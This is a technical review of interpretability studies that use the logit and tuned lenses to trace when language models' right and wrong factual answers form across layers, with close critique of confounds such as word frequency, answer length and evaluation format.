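Isaac Barrow was a seventeenth-century English mathematician. After "The expertise of Isaac Barrow is in the field of", the model gave the right answer. After "What is Isaac Barrow's professional field? It is", it continued with "not clear from the provided biographical information". The successful and failed curves show the probability of the first token of "mathematics" under the first and second wordings, and the hallucinated curve shows the probability of "not" under the second. Under the second wording, "mathematics" had a low probability at every layer with both lenses. "Not" appeared close to the last layer under the logit lens, but was present from the first layer onward under the tuned lens.

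### Why the two lenses disagree

The averages over each relation look much like the Barrow example.

| Lens | Right answer, when recalled | Wrong output |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | rises at around layer 20 | becomes readable in the last two layers |
| Tuned lens | rises at around layer 20 | visible well before layer 20, often from the start |

Recalled answers appear to come early and wrong ones late under the logit lens, but the order reverses under the tuned lens. Jiang and colleagues combined the two results into one account, in which a recalled answer passes through an extraction point at around layer 20, where the model retrieves the fact and starts to represent it in the output format. A wrong output skips this step. The model guesses it from the start and converts the guess into the output format only at the end.

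This account is possible, but the design of the lenses could produce the same disagreement without any early guess. After the first layer, the state at the end of the prompt mostly reflects the word "is" and perhaps a few words before it. Suppose that "not" follows "It is" in 4% of ordinary text and "mathematics" in 0.001% (the numbers are invented). A tuned lens is trained to predict the final output, so its best prediction at this depth is close to those base rates. It will give "not" about 4%, and the trained constant $b_\ell$ can supply much of that whatever the state is. The early trace of "not" then reflects how sentences with "It is" tend to continue, rather than anything about Isaac Barrow.

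The logit lens, by contrast, detects a token only once the state holds it in the output stage's format, so a token that the last layers write will appear late even if it was predictable earlier. The logit lens is also biased toward some tokens. Belrose and colleagues compared the average probability that each lens gives every vocabulary entry with the average from the model's last layer. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens was off by about 4 to 5 bits at most layers, whereas the final outputs of a small and a large Pythia model differed by only 0.0068 bits. A token's late appearance under the logit lens therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model's answer was settled late.

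The curves show that the wrong outputs were predictable in early layers and written in late ones. They do not show when the model settled on those outputs, because each curve tracks the probability of one chosen token, and that probability can be visible before the token is the most probable one. Neither table entry for wrong outputs is therefore a settling layer.

The wordings also differ in what can follow them. "In the field of" calls for the name of a field, while "It is" allows almost anything, including common words, which tend to lead in early layers. If the wordings that fail end in open phrases more often than those that succeed, the tuned lens will show an early wrong output for that reason alone, and the pattern should disappear when all prompts call for the same kind of answer.

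### How often each answer leads

Ranks are closer than probabilities to what a settling layer measures. Jiang and colleagues used the logit lens to count how often each of the three tokens ranked first, or in the top five, at each layer. For each relation, they took the highest share at any layer before the output, then averaged these peaks across relations.

| Token followed | Top-ranked | In the top five |
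|---|---|---|
| Right answer, successful wording | 77.57% | 93.21% |
| Right answer, failing wording | 31.28% | 56.71% |
| Wrong output, failing wording | 68.04% | 92.70% |

The share of answers on top at the last layer before the output cannot exceed the peak share. So, averaged over relations, at least 22% of the right answers and at least 32% of the wrong ones were not yet on top at that layer and settled only at the output. Wrong answers seem to settle slightly later by this measure, but the difference is too small to help much in judging a single answer. If both peaks fall at that last layer, a program that labels every answer already on top there as right, and the rest as wrong, would classify 55% of an equal mix of right and wrong answers correctly.

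The middle row shows that the right answer led at the best layer in 31% of the runs that went wrong. The researchers show a case in which it rose as strongly as in a successful run before later layers suppressed it. They conclude that most of these errors happen because the model never retrieves the fact, and a minority because it retrieves the fact and then loses it.

To find where recall fails, the researchers measured how much each attention block and feed-forward block pushed the state towards each token. In successful runs, both kinds of block contributed to the right answer at around layer 20. In failing runs, the feed-forward blocks of the last layers pushed the state away from the right answer and towards the wrong output. The researchers also set the output of single blocks to zero in more than 200 pairs of prompts. Doing this at the subject's name had a clear effect in successful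 runs but made little difference in failing ones, which suggests that in failing runs the model had made less use of the name from early on.

### Evasions among the errors

The output about Barrow's "biographical information" is closer to an admission of ignorance than to a false claim about his profession. The researchers sorted a random sample of about 200 errors by hand. The model named a wrong entity in 109 cases, expressed uncertainty in 38, and wrote something irrelevant in 57, so nearly half of the errors did not give a rival answer. The mix was about the same for obscure and popular subjects.

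The average curve for wrong outputs therefore combines cities and professions with words like "not", "a" or "the" that open an evasive or irrelevant phrase. Such words are easy to predict from the end of the prompt, which could explain the early rise under the tuned lens. Comparing recall with guessing would require separate curves for the 109 wrong entities.

*Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) examined 300 trivia questions that a model answered correctly before extra training but got wrong afterwards under an exact-match test. In 77.3% of them, the new output had the wrong format or too many words, and only a minority named a wrong entity. Adding four worked examples to the prompt recovered 90% of the lost answers. The number of failed recalls therefore depends a good deal on how strictly the test judges an answer's form.

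### A classifier trained on the curves

If the curves of right and wrong outputs differ, a program could use them to detect errors. Jiang and colleagues trained a support vector machine, a standard method for drawing a boundary between two classes. Its input is the probability, at every layer, of the token the model output, under one lens or both. The classifier doesn't need the right answer, so it could in principle run on new questions. They trained it on 80% of the curves, tested it on the remaining 20%, and repeated this on three other language models. The figures are the share of outputs it classified correctly.

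| Model | Both lenses | Tuned lens only | Logit lens only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 87.9% | 85.4% | 83.9% |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 87.8% | 84.0% | 84.9% |
| OPT-6.7B | 86.5% | 85.8% | 85.6% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 82.2% | 76.4% | 82.4% |

The best accuracy was 87.9%, given as 88% in the paper's abstract. Using both lenses raised accuracy by two to three points over the better single lens on the two Llama models, but helped little or not at all on the others. These accuracies are high for such a simple input, but there are several reasons not to attribute them to the depth at which an answer forms.

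The most serious problem is the model's confidence in its final output. A curve with one value per layer ends at or very near the probability the model gives that output, and the researchers note that wrong outputs do not reach a notably high probability at the last layer. A classifier that used only this number might do nearly as well, but the results table doesn't include that baseline. In Kubaty and colleagues' image classifiers, the earlier exits added almost nothing to the current one.

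Confidence alone would miss some errors. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) tested Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B on questions that each model answered correctly and consistently when asked directly, then varied the prompt until it made mistakes. The models gave 9 to 43% of the resulting wrong answers with high certainty, depending on the model and setting. A classifier would have to catch these high-certainty errors to show that the curves add information beyond confidence.

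Another concern is that the researchers shuffled all the curves before splitting them into training and test sets, so prompts with the same relation, wording and even subject can appear in both. If "What is X's professional field? It is" usually gets an evasive answer, the classifier can learn what curves look like after that phrase and label them as errors. It would then be detecting a bad prompt, which is useful but is not evidence about recall. Testing the classifier on relations left out of training would help check for this.

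Accuracy is also hard to interpret without knowing what share of the test outputs were wrong. If 80% were wrong, a program that labeled every output as wrong would be 80% accurate. Papers on newer detectors usually report AUROC, which does not have this weakness.

The type of classifier also affects whether we can tell which layers carry the signal. The researchers call theirs linear, which would give each layer a readable weight. But they also report using the default settings of scikit-learn's SVC class, which produce a curved boundary.

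### Two ways to miss a fact

Jiang and colleagues' results from silencing blocks suggest that recall can go wrong early, at the subject's name, or late, at the end of the prompt. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations*, treat these as separate kinds of error. They divide the recall process that Cheang and colleagues also assume into two steps, either of which can fail. First, feed-forward blocks in the lower layers enrich the state at the subject's name. Then attention blocks in the upper layers extract the requested attribute.

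The researchers used about 80,000 fill-in prompts from a collection called ParaRel. For each error, they used the logit lens to read the outputs of the feed-forward blocks at the subject's last token. If the right answer ranked in the top 1% of the vocabulary (320 tokens for Llama-2) at any layer, they assumed that enrichment had worked and classed the error as a failure of extraction. Otherwise they classed it as a failure of enrichment.

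| Model | Accuracy | Enrichment failures | Extraction failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 (7B) | 49.7% | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| Pythia (6.9B) | 24.8% | 30.2% | 69.8% |
| GPT-J (6B) | 26.6% | 67.3% | 32.7% |

To check the classification, they added random noise to the subject's vectors and kept the noise that made the model prefer the true answer. They then swapped the output of one block at a time between the noisy and original runs to find which blocks caused the error. Enrichment failures came mostly from feed-forward blocks in the lower layers, at the subject's name, while extraction failures came mostly from attention blocks in the upper layers, just before the answer.

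The two groups also differ in ways that do not depend on the 1% threshold. In extraction failures, the subject's vector was strongly associated with the right answer (1.17 on average) and even more strongly with the wrong one (1.69). In enrichment failures, both associations were weaker, at 0.47 and 0.81. Random noise failed to turn the model towards the true answer in 86% of attempts for enrichment failures but only 45% for extraction failures, as one would expect if the model is close to the right answer when extraction fails. The model's uncertainty did little to distinguish the groups. The researchers write that the model is less certain when enrichment fails, but the averages in their table show the opposite. Entropy, which is higher when the model is less certain, was 4.54 for enrichment failures and 4.76 for extraction failures.

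The proportions are much less certain than the distinction. An answer counts if it ranks in the top 1% at any of 32 layers. If its rank were random and independent across layers, this would happen more than a quarter of the time even if the model had stored nothing. Real layers are not independent, but the answers to some relations, such as major languages and countries, may rank high for almost any subject. So some "extraction failures" are probably facts the model never stored. The researchers also acknowledge that the logit lens is least reliable in early layers, which is where the enrichment step takes place.

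Cheang and colleagues found nearly the reverse proportions in newer models. Only 16% of Llama-3-8B's errors depended on the subject as strongly as the average correct answer does, while Yu, Cao and colleagues classed 78% of Llama-2's errors as failures of extraction. The models and questions may explain some of this difference, but the criteria also differ greatly in strictness. In both studies, errors with a strong link to the subject resembled successful recall inside the network. This resemblance makes it harder to train a model to decline the questions behind those errors. When Cheang and colleagues trained a model to decline questions it would get wrong while still answering those it knew, it learned to refuse 82% of the questions behind errors with a weak link to the subject, but only 33% of those behind errors with a strong one.

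Comparing wordings of the same fact could help to tell the two failures apart. In these models, the state at each position depends only on the text up to that position. Two of the prompts that Jiang and colleagues wrote for fields of work begin with the name, as in "Isaac Barrow works in the field of" and "Isaac Barrow's domain of work is", so the states at his name are identical in both. If the model answers one and misses the other, enrichment at the name cannot be the reason, and the fact must have been lost later. Enrichment can differ only when the text before the name differs, as it does between "The expertise of" and "What is". The published curves average over both kinds of pair.

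The distinction suggests that errors are unlikely to share a single settling pattern. If enrichment fails, the model has little to use except the form of the question, and its output could settle early. If extraction fails, the right and wrong attributes compete in the upper layers, so the answer should settle late. Neither team measured settling layers for the two groups, so these are predictions.

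### Newer models

Rewording still causes errors in much stronger models. Yu, Wu and colleagues trained a model to write paraphrases that keep a question's meaning but make other models fail. On SimpleQuestions, with one such paraphrase per question, GPT-5 missed 10% of the questions it had answered correctly. With the worst of five, it missed 26%. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 35% and 71%. These rates are for deliberately difficult paraphrases, and another language model judged whether they kept the original meaning.

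Ordinary rewording has less effect. Calderon and colleagues ran 104 statistical tests across their 13 models, comparing questions that stayed close to the Wikipedia text with natural rephrasings, and found no significant difference in performance. The two results are compatible, because a model can gain some facts and lose others under a new wording and still have the same average. They suggest that no wording is generally better than another, and that errors of this kind occur mostly on facts whose recall was already unstable.

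*On the Tip of the Tongue* (Ruscio and Thompson, 2026) is the closest replication of the paired design. They tested eight models from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Mistral families and, in a further run, five Qwen3 models. To prevent evasive openings, they put three worked examples before every question, and at least 94.7% of the fully correct outputs then began directly with the answer. They kept the question unchanged and varied only the formatting and the instruction around it. Each of the eight main models produced 18 to 45 pairs in which one version succeeded and the other failed.

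They took the internal state at the end of the successful prompt, three quarters of the way up the network, inserted it into the failing run at the same depth and let the remaining layers continue. The failing run then produced the first token of the right answer in 56 to 89% of cases. A state from a successful prompt about a different question did so in at most 12%, so the transferred state carried something specific to the fact, not just a better format. By that depth, which is layer 24 in Llama-3.1-8B, most of the difference between recalling a fact and missing it is already present. This agrees with the rise at around layer 20 in the older Llama model.

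The difference does not come from a single layer, though. Replacing only the outputs of feed-forward blocks in the last quarter of the layers restored the right token in 50 to 90% of cases. Replacing as many blocks as the whole last quarter contains restored it in 39 to 74% of cases in the middle of the network and 21 to 45% in the early layers. These experiments track the right answer, so they don't show when the wrong one settles. Ruscio and Thompson also describe an error that anyone reading the last layers could make. Common software returns the final state already rescaled, and an earlier version of their study rescaled it again. The top token then matched the model's real output in only 16 to 88% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 96 to 100% after the correction.

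Kim, Yoo and Oh (2025), in *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics*, used the tuned lens to measure the settling layer itself in five models on 11 collections of multiple-choice questions. They compared only the letters of the answer options, so evasions and open endings could not affect the result. They did not find the early-settling wrong answers that Jiang and colleagues had reported. The probabilities of right and wrong answers rose sharply at similar layers, and wrong answers settled slightly later, if anything. Of the 85 correlations between being wrong and settling late, 81 were positive, and the largest was 0.48. The researchers report that 80% were below 0.3, but their table gives 58 of 85, or 68%. A correlation of 0.3 accounts for only 9% of the variation.

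Unlike the paired design, their experiment compared different questions, so a wrong letter may come from a missing fact, a failed recall or a mistake in reasoning. Still, it is strong evidence against a general rule that wrong answers appear first under the tuned lens. In two of the five models, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B-Instruct, wrong answers were delayed significantly more on the tests where the model performed better. They found no significant trend in the two largest models, which have 12 and 13 billion parameters.

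## How word frequency and answer length move the settling layer

In a multiple-choice test, every answer is a single letter, and no letter is much rarer than the others. This may partly explain why Kim, Yoo and Oh found so little difference between right and wrong answers. Answers to open questions vary far more in length and word frequency, and might be "Paris", "New York City", or a phrase that opens with "the" or "not". If short or common words settle earlier than long or rare ones, whether or not they are right, then a comparison of right and wrong answers partly measures differences in their wording.

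Gupta and colleagues measured these effects in four open models: GPT2-XL (48 layers) and Pythia-6.9B, Llama2-7B and Llama3-8B (32 layers each). They read the layers with the tuned lens, using the versions its inventors had published for these models.

### Common words in the early layers

The researchers first counted how often each token occurs in the English Wikipedia. The ten most frequent tokens make up about a quarter of the text. The next 90 make up 16 to 20%, the 900 after those make up a similar share, and tens of thousands of rarer tokens make up the rest. They then gave the models Wikipedia passages cut off at random points and recorded the top-ranked token at every layer.

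At the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, more than 75% of the top-ranked tokens were among the ten most frequent, compared with about a third of the model's final predictions. In Llama3-8B, the shares were 57% and 30%. Tokens outside the thousand most frequent were top-ranked in about 10% of cases at the first layer and roughly four times as many at the final layer.

Later layers replace most of these early top-ranked tokens. In both models, the overturn rate at layer 1 was about 80% for the ten most frequent tokens and close to 100% for those outside the thousand most frequent. The rate fell in deeper layers.

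The Pythia figures allow a rough estimate of how much frequency matters. If 75% of first-layer leaders are very common tokens, and 20% of these match the final prediction, then a very common token leads at both ends in 15% of all cases. Very common tokens make up about 33% of final predictions, so nearly half of them already led at layer 1. For final predictions outside the top thousand, the share is close to zero. A common word can therefore look settled almost from the start. (The overturn rate compares only the two ends, so some of these tokens may have lost the lead in between.)

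In Gupta and colleagues' explanation of the pattern, a common word is the best prediction available to an early layer, because that layer has combined little of the text and the model stores most of its facts in later layers. They call the whole process "guess-then-refine". Predictions of well-known facts also start as guesses in this sense, so such a guess is not a confabulation.

### Is it the model or the lens?

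Under the logit lens the pattern reverses, and tokens outside the thousand most frequent dominate the early-layer predictions. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to the logit lens failing to decode early states. If a reading is close to arbitrary, it will usually be a rare token, because nearly all of the vocabulary falls outside the top thousand.

Part of the cause is that the format of a model's internal representations drifts from layer to layer and often changes sharply at the last one, as Belrose and colleagues described. They also found a few dimensions that vary enormously at some layers but not at others. In more than half the layers of BLOOM and OPT-125M, the logit lens often just returned the token the model had most recently read. Such readings make almost any answer seem to settle late.

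The tuned lens could have the opposite problem of favouring common words whatever the hidden state contains. To check this, Gupta and colleagues averaged each token's probability over many passages. In Pythia-6.9B, the tuned lens's averages matched those of the last layer, while the logit lens gave common tokens far too little probability in early layers.

So the tuned lens does not overpredict common words on average. But a lens that defaulted to base rates, as the tuned lens may have done with "not" in the Isaac Barrow example, would also pass this test. Common words may dominate at layer 1 because the state there contains little information about what comes next, rather than because the model has proposed them.

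Frequent tokens contribute most to the lens's training loss, and "the" alone makes up 4 to 5% of the text. The researchers therefore also retrained the lens with the weight of "the" cut by a factor of 1,000, making it count about as much as a token ranked between 101 and 1,000 by frequency. If the lens had ranked "the" highly only because of its weight in training, "the" should have largely disappeared from the top rank, but it was still the second most common top-ranked token in the early layers of Pythia-6.9B.

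This is good evidence, though it concerns a single word. The lens adjusts the whole state rather than each token separately, so training on "of" and "and" at full weight could also raise the probability of "the". Reducing the weight of all ten common tokens together would be a stricter test. Gupta and colleagues also point out that the same loss trains the lens at every layer, yet common words dominate only the early layers, so the difference must come from the states.

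Belrose and colleagues also tested the tuned lens causally. They searched for the directions in the model's state that most affected the lens, then erased those directions from the model. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the effects on the lens and on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89. Every direction important to the lens was also important to the model, but erasing directions that barely affected the lens still changed the model's output a little.

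These results are for ordinary text. *LatentLens* (2026) tested tuned lenses at the positions where a language model processes parts of an image. In one of four models, tuned lenses made 1.8 percentage points more of these positions interpretable than the logit lens did, but they made fewer interpretable in the other three. A tuned lens therefore needs checking on the kind of input it will be used on.

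Early layers also reflect frequency when researchers examine them without a vocabulary lens. *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models* (2022) fitted a bell-shaped distribution to the states at each layer of three models. In lower layers, rare tokens had more unusual states than common ones, but this difference shrank in higher layers. These results concern the tokens the models were reading, so they do not show which tokens an early layer would predict.

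### Function words, names and longer answers

Gupta and colleagues tested how the kind of word affects depth. They took 100,000 passages for each part of speech and recorded the first-appearance layer of the token the model finally predicted. For facts, they used prompts from MQuAKE, such as "The Statue of Liberty is located in", and kept only those the model completed correctly. The averages are approximate.

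| Predicted token | Pythia-6.9B | Llama3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Determiner, such as "the" | layer 5 | layer 5 |
| Noun, verb or adjective | layer 20 | layer 20 |
| One-token fact | layer 15 | layer 20 |
| First token of a longer fact | layer 25 | layer 25 |

When the analysis was repeated with the settling layer, function words and punctuation again settled at earlier layers than content words. At layer 10, the top-ranked token was almost twice as likely to match the final prediction when that prediction was a function word or punctuation mark.

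The researchers conclude that recalling a fact takes more depth than producing a function word. But ordinary nouns and verbs also appear near layer 20, and most of them are not recalled facts, so the one-token facts may appear late mainly because they are content words.

Frequency alone does not explain the order either. *Early Exit Is a Natural Capability in Transformer-based Models* (2024) found that punctuation needed the fewest layers of any part of speech in translation models, although it made up only 0.12% of the words. How predictable a token is from the preceding text probably matters more than how common it is.

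Training data also affects when a token settles. *Per-Token Fixed-Point Convergence in Depth-Recurrent Transformers* (2026) studied models that reuse the same layers and can stop at a different depth for each token, so the stopping point can be measured without a lens. In a model trained on educational web pages, spaces stopped after 3.58 steps on average, numerals after 3.81, punctuation after 4.16 and words after 4.25. In a model trained on simple stories, numerals took longest, perhaps because the stories contain easy arithmetic that benefits from extra steps.

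In answers of several tokens, later tokens tend to appear at much earlier layers than the first. In three-token facts, Pythia-6.9B's first token appeared at about layer 27, the second at 20 and the third at 12. Once the model has written "New", "York" is easy to predict whether or not New York is the right answer. In the translation models, the first fragment of a word likewise needed more layers than the rest.

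Gupta and colleagues suggest that the first token of a long answer is harder because the model must anticipate the tokens that follow. Another possible explanation is word frequency. Tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, keep common strings as single tokens and split rare ones into several. One-token answers therefore tend to be more common names, so any difference between short and long answers may be partly due to frequency.

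The averages for different positions also cover different facts. For two-token answers in Pythia-6.9B, the first-token average covers 353 prompts and the second-token average covers 2,085, presumably because the model often gets the second token right once it has the first. Some of the fall from layer 27 to layer 12 may therefore come from the difference in prompts.

These differences are large enough to determine the result of an experiment. Among correct answers from Pythia-6.9B, a three-token fact appears 12 layers later than a one-token fact if researchers look at its first token, 3 layers earlier if they look at its last, and about 5 layers later if they average all three.

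*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that wrong answers tend to be longer than right ones, and that length alone often detects them as well as far more elaborate methods do. If an experiment measures only the first token, wrong answers could therefore seem to settle late simply because they are longer. Evasive answers would make the average settling layer earlier, since many open with a common word. Depending on the mix, wrong answers could seem to settle earlier than right ones, later, or at the same depth.

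Repetition has a similar effect. Chen and colleagues show a response in which gpt-oss-120B works out the answer "13". The token settles in a late layer the first time, then appears in earlier layers when the model writes it again. An answer that is already in the question or in the model's reasoning may settle early because the model can copy it.

### Two phases in multiple-choice questions

When a task has a fixed list of answers, the model must identify the options as well as choose one. Gupta and colleagues studied this on tests such as MMLU, an exam with options A to D, and SST, in which the model labels a film review positive or negative. By the middle layers, the valid options had usually risen to the top ranks. The later layers then reordered them to select the answer.

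The researchers define a transition layer between these phases as the first layer at which the options fill all the top ranks. On MMLU, the top four tokens must be the four answer letters. To test whether the computation really changes at this layer, they replaced internal states using activation patching, a method Ruscio and Thompson also used. The transition layer predicted where the change occurred in GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B and Llama2-7B, but not in Llama3-8B.

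The criterion seems too strict for Llama3-8B. On MMLU, only three of the four letters reached the top four in time, and sometimes one of the leading tokens was a lower-case letter. On SST, "neutral" ranked high although it was not an option. In one example, "positive" led from layer 19, but "neutral" was still second at layer 28. The two phases therefore overlap, since an answer can take the lead before the other allowed option reaches second place.

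Hu applied the logit lens to ordinary text and found a similar order. Probability became concentrated on a few tokens around the middle of the network, well before the top-ranked token stopped changing.

On multiple-choice questions, a model that doesn't know the answer still has to identify the options before it can pick one. Its guess is therefore unlikely to settle in the first layers, where the option letters are not yet the top-ranked predictions. Much of the depth at which a multiple-choice answer settles then reflects the test format, which is the same for right and wrong answers.

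### Right and wrong recall compared

In an appendix, Gupta and colleagues compare right and wrong answers to factual questions. Wrong answers are harder to study because it is not obvious whether they are answers at all, or where they end. After "The capital of USA is", a model might write "New York", which is a false claim, or "the best city in the world", which is a remark. They let the model write five or six tokens, then used another language model, Gemini 2.5, to judge whether the output stated a fact and which tokens belonged to it. They kept only the false claims, which removed the evasive and irrelevant outputs that complicated the results of Jiang and colleagues.

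They then tracked the tokens of each wrong answer through the layers. As with right answers, the first token appeared at a later layer than the last. Right answers of several tokens had taken more layers than one-token answers, but wrong answers did not show this difference. The researchers hypothesize that starting a long answer takes less processing when the model is not recalling the true fact.

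This would fit the hypothesis that confabulated answers settle early because they skip retrieval, but the evidence is weak. The researchers present the result as curves with a short description. They don't report the number of wrong answers, a significance test, or a check of Gemini's judgements against human ones. The result also compares long wrong answers with short ones, and the gap between them could close because the long ones appear earlier, as the hypothesis requires, or because the short ones appear later.

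Right and wrong answers can differ in length, because the fact determines only the length of a right answer. Word frequency could also produce the result. A model that cannot find an obscure place name may fall back on a famous one such as "New York", whose first token is common and so tends to appear in early layers. The researchers did not match the two groups on frequency. They also did not separate failed recall from confabulation, so even if the result held up, it would not show which takes fewer layers.

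An answer's early appearance does not by itself show that the model used less effort. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) measured how much each layer contributes by skipping it and recording how later computations changed. The average depth of the layers that mattered did not increase with the difficulty of mathematics problems or with the number of reasoning steps in MQuAKE questions, which come from the same collection that Gupta and colleagues used. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (Hu, Zhou and Zhang, 2025) likewise found that Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters do not use more layers on harder tasks.

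These findings are compatible with the lens results because a lens shows when the output becomes readable, while skipping layers shows which ones the model relies on. A wrong answer readable at layer 15 may still go through as much computation as a right one readable at layer 25.

### Comparing like with like

The settling layer can seem to show whether a model knows an answer when it only reflects the kind of word the answer opens with. In a made-up example, suppose that answers opening with a function word settle at layer 5 and those opening with a name settle at layer 20, whether they are right or wrong. If 5% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones open with a function word, right answers settle at layer 19.3 on average and wrong ones at 15.5. Late settling would then predict correctness with an AUROC of 0.63, even though the settling layer can't distinguish a right name from a wrong one.

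Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Target-Token Asymmetry Can Masquerade As Depth Specialization*, found a case of this kind. They disturbed either the first or the last third of a model's layers and measured the loss of accuracy on mathematics solutions and on Wikipedia text. Early layers appeared to be especially important for mathematics in all five models they tested.

The effect came from whitespace, which made up 8 to 10% of the tokens that the models had to predict in the mathematics solutions, compared with under 3% in Wikipedia. In the three models analysed by token type, only whitespace showed the effect, and removing it reversed the overall result. Repeating the experiment on more models had not exposed the problem, because every model was tested on much the same mix of tokens.

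The best way to control for the word when studying settling layers is to compare right and wrong answers that use the same word. A researcher could ask a model where thousands of people were born, always in the same wording, and collect every "Paris" answer. Some of these answers will be right and others wrong, but all will have the same first token, length and type. The AUROC for "Paris" would then measure how well the settling layer separates the right answers from the wrong ones. Repeating this for other cities and averaging the results would give an overall figure.

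The researcher would also need to match the people by how well known they are. Calderon and colleagues found that rare facts are recalled less well, so the wrong answers will involve more obscure people. The researcher should also leave out questions that mention the answer, and use both lenses, since they gave opposite results for missed facts.

If too few words occur in both groups, the researcher can match answers by number of tokens, frequency of the first token and type, such as city or year. The researcher can also remove the effect of length statistically and check whether the settling layer still correlates with correctness. *The First Token Knows* (2026) instead removed the effect of correctness to check whether a confidence score based on an answer's first token still correlated with length. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, the correlation was between −0.13 and −0.16 in three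 models before the adjustment and between −0.02 and −0.04 after it. On TriviaQA, another such set, two of the three models still had correlations of −0.17 and −0.18 after the adjustment.

Matching answers on word frequency can also remove a real difference between known and guessed answers. If a model that lacks a fact tends to answer with a famous name, then a common name is weak evidence of a guess, and matching discards that evidence. But anyone can check how common a name is without looking inside the model. The matched comparison shows whether the settling layer adds any evidence beyond the name's frequency.

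Another check would be to replace the person's name with a neutral phrase such as "this person". If "Paris" still leads from the same layer, its early lead comes from the wording of the question and doesn't show whether the model knows where the named person was born.

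## Tracking the correct answer instead of the given one

The settling layer is defined for the answer a model gives. A researcher can instead follow the correct answer through the layers, even on questions the model gets wrong, as Jiang and colleagues did for their failing prompts. The two approaches can give very different results. Of the two invented models asked for the capital of France, one ends on "Paris", which first leads at layer 4 of 8. The other ends on "Lyon", and "Paris" never leads, so a researcher tracking the correct answer has no layer to record.

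*MechLens* (Gao, 2026) records the final layer in such cases. If we apply that rule to top-ranked tokens, the second model scores 8 and the two models average 6, which suggests that the fact emerges three quarters of the way up. But the correct answer becomes the top-ranked token halfway up in one model and never does in the other.

### When the correct answer enters the top ten

Gao takes the first token $a$ of the correct answer and uses the logit lens to find its rank at every layer. The emergence layer is the earliest one at which the token is among the top ten:

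$$e(a) = \min\{\ell : \text{rank}_\ell(a) \leq 10\}$$

$e(a)$ is the first intermediate layer at which the token reaches the top ten. If it never does, Gao sets $e(a)$ to the final layer, whether or not the model gives that answer. The table shows the results for 817 questions.

| Model | Layers | Mean emergence layer | Answers absent until the final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-6.9B | 32 | 30.8 | 93.4% |
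| Gemma-7B | 28 | 27.4 | 89.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 27.3 | 85.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48 | 46.0 | 77.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 29.4 | 71.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 32 | 26.3 | 27.1% |

Gao calls the pattern "late crystallization" and concludes that factual knowledge stays implicit in the intermediate layers, then abruptly becomes explicit at the end. If this is right, recalled facts normally settle late, and an answer that settles early is more likely to be a guess.

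### Late or never

The questions come from *TruthfulQA*, a test designed to make models fail. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote questions that some people get wrong because of a popular misconception, such as what happens if you smash a mirror. They tried a first batch on GPT-3 and dropped those it consistently answered correctly, which left 437. They then used that experience to write another 380. On the multiple-choice version, no model they tested did significantly better than random guessing.

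Gao's models did poorly too. Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, all base models with no training to follow instructions, ranked the one true option first on only 19 to 22% of the questions. On the rest, the correct answer may be missing from the intermediate layers simply because the model was not going to give it. The measure assigns the final layer both to a fact that emerges only there and to a fact the model never retrieves.

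Gao also applied a stricter measure, which required the correct token to rank first instead of in the top ten. The correct token did not rank first at any intermediate layer of Qwen2.5-7B on any of the 817 questions. In Jiang and colleagues' successful prompts, the right answer ranked first at the best intermediate layer 78% of the time. Jiang and colleagues used a different model, but a gap this large also suggests that Qwen was rarely about to produce the token Gao was tracking.

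The first token of the correct answer often does not carry the fact. Hugging Face's *truthful qa* reproduces the questions with their reference answers, most of which are full sentences. The true and false answers about the signing of the Declaration of Independence all begin "The Declaration of Independence was signed on" and differ only at the date. For "Who is the bell-ringer of Notre Dame?", the only answer that counts as correct is "I have no comment", because Quasimodo is fictional. If a model answers "Quasimodo" and "I" never reaches the top ten, Gao's rule records a fact as emerging at the final layer.

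Gao checked later tokens on 100 questions and found that their average emergence layer differed by less than half a layer. But when most values are at the maximum, the averages will be close whichever tokens are used.

### Do the checks rule this out?

Because the logit lens can miss information in early layers, Gao repeated the measurement with a tuned lens. It found that 85.7% of answers were absent until the final layer, almost the same as the 85.9% found with the logit lens.

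The two lenses give similar totals for early answers, but the answers themselves are mostly different. The lenses gave the same emergence layer on 74.9% of the questions, so at most 74.9% of the answers can be at the final layer under both. At least 11% of the answers are therefore at the final layer under the logit lens but earlier under the tuned lens. That is at least three quarters of the 14.3% that appear early under the tuned lens. Two unrelated lenses with these totals would put 73.6% of answers at the final layer under both, so the agreement may be no better than chance.

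The depths also differ between the lenses. Judging from the averages, answers that appear early do so at about layer 23 under the logit lens and layer 8 under the tuned lens, though many of the tuned lens's early answers may simply open with a common word. But most correct answers are missing under either lens, which we would also expect if the model does not give them.

Gao also removed the model's final rescaling step and found exactly the same emergence layers. Part of that step divides all scores by the same number, which cannot change their order, so at least that part could not have affected the result.

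The sentiment control was meant to show that late emergence is specific to facts. In Qwen2.5-7B, 0.5% of answers emerged late on SST-2, a film-review task, compared with 84.9% on a matching sample of factual questions.

| Model | Late on sentiment | Late on facts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.5% | 84.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 2.0% | 26.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.5% | 70.4% |
| Gemma-7B | 100% | 89.8% |
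| Pythia-6.9B | 100% | 93.4% |

Gao leaves Gemma and Pythia (the last two rows) out of the comparison because they can't do the sentiment task without worked examples. Yet both models received the highest possible score for late emergence. The same could happen on factual questions the models can't answer.

Qwen's low score is also ambiguous, because both labels, "positive" and "negative", may be in the top ten well before the model has judged the review, as in Gupta and colleagues' tests with fixed options. A researcher could test this by tracking the wrong label too.

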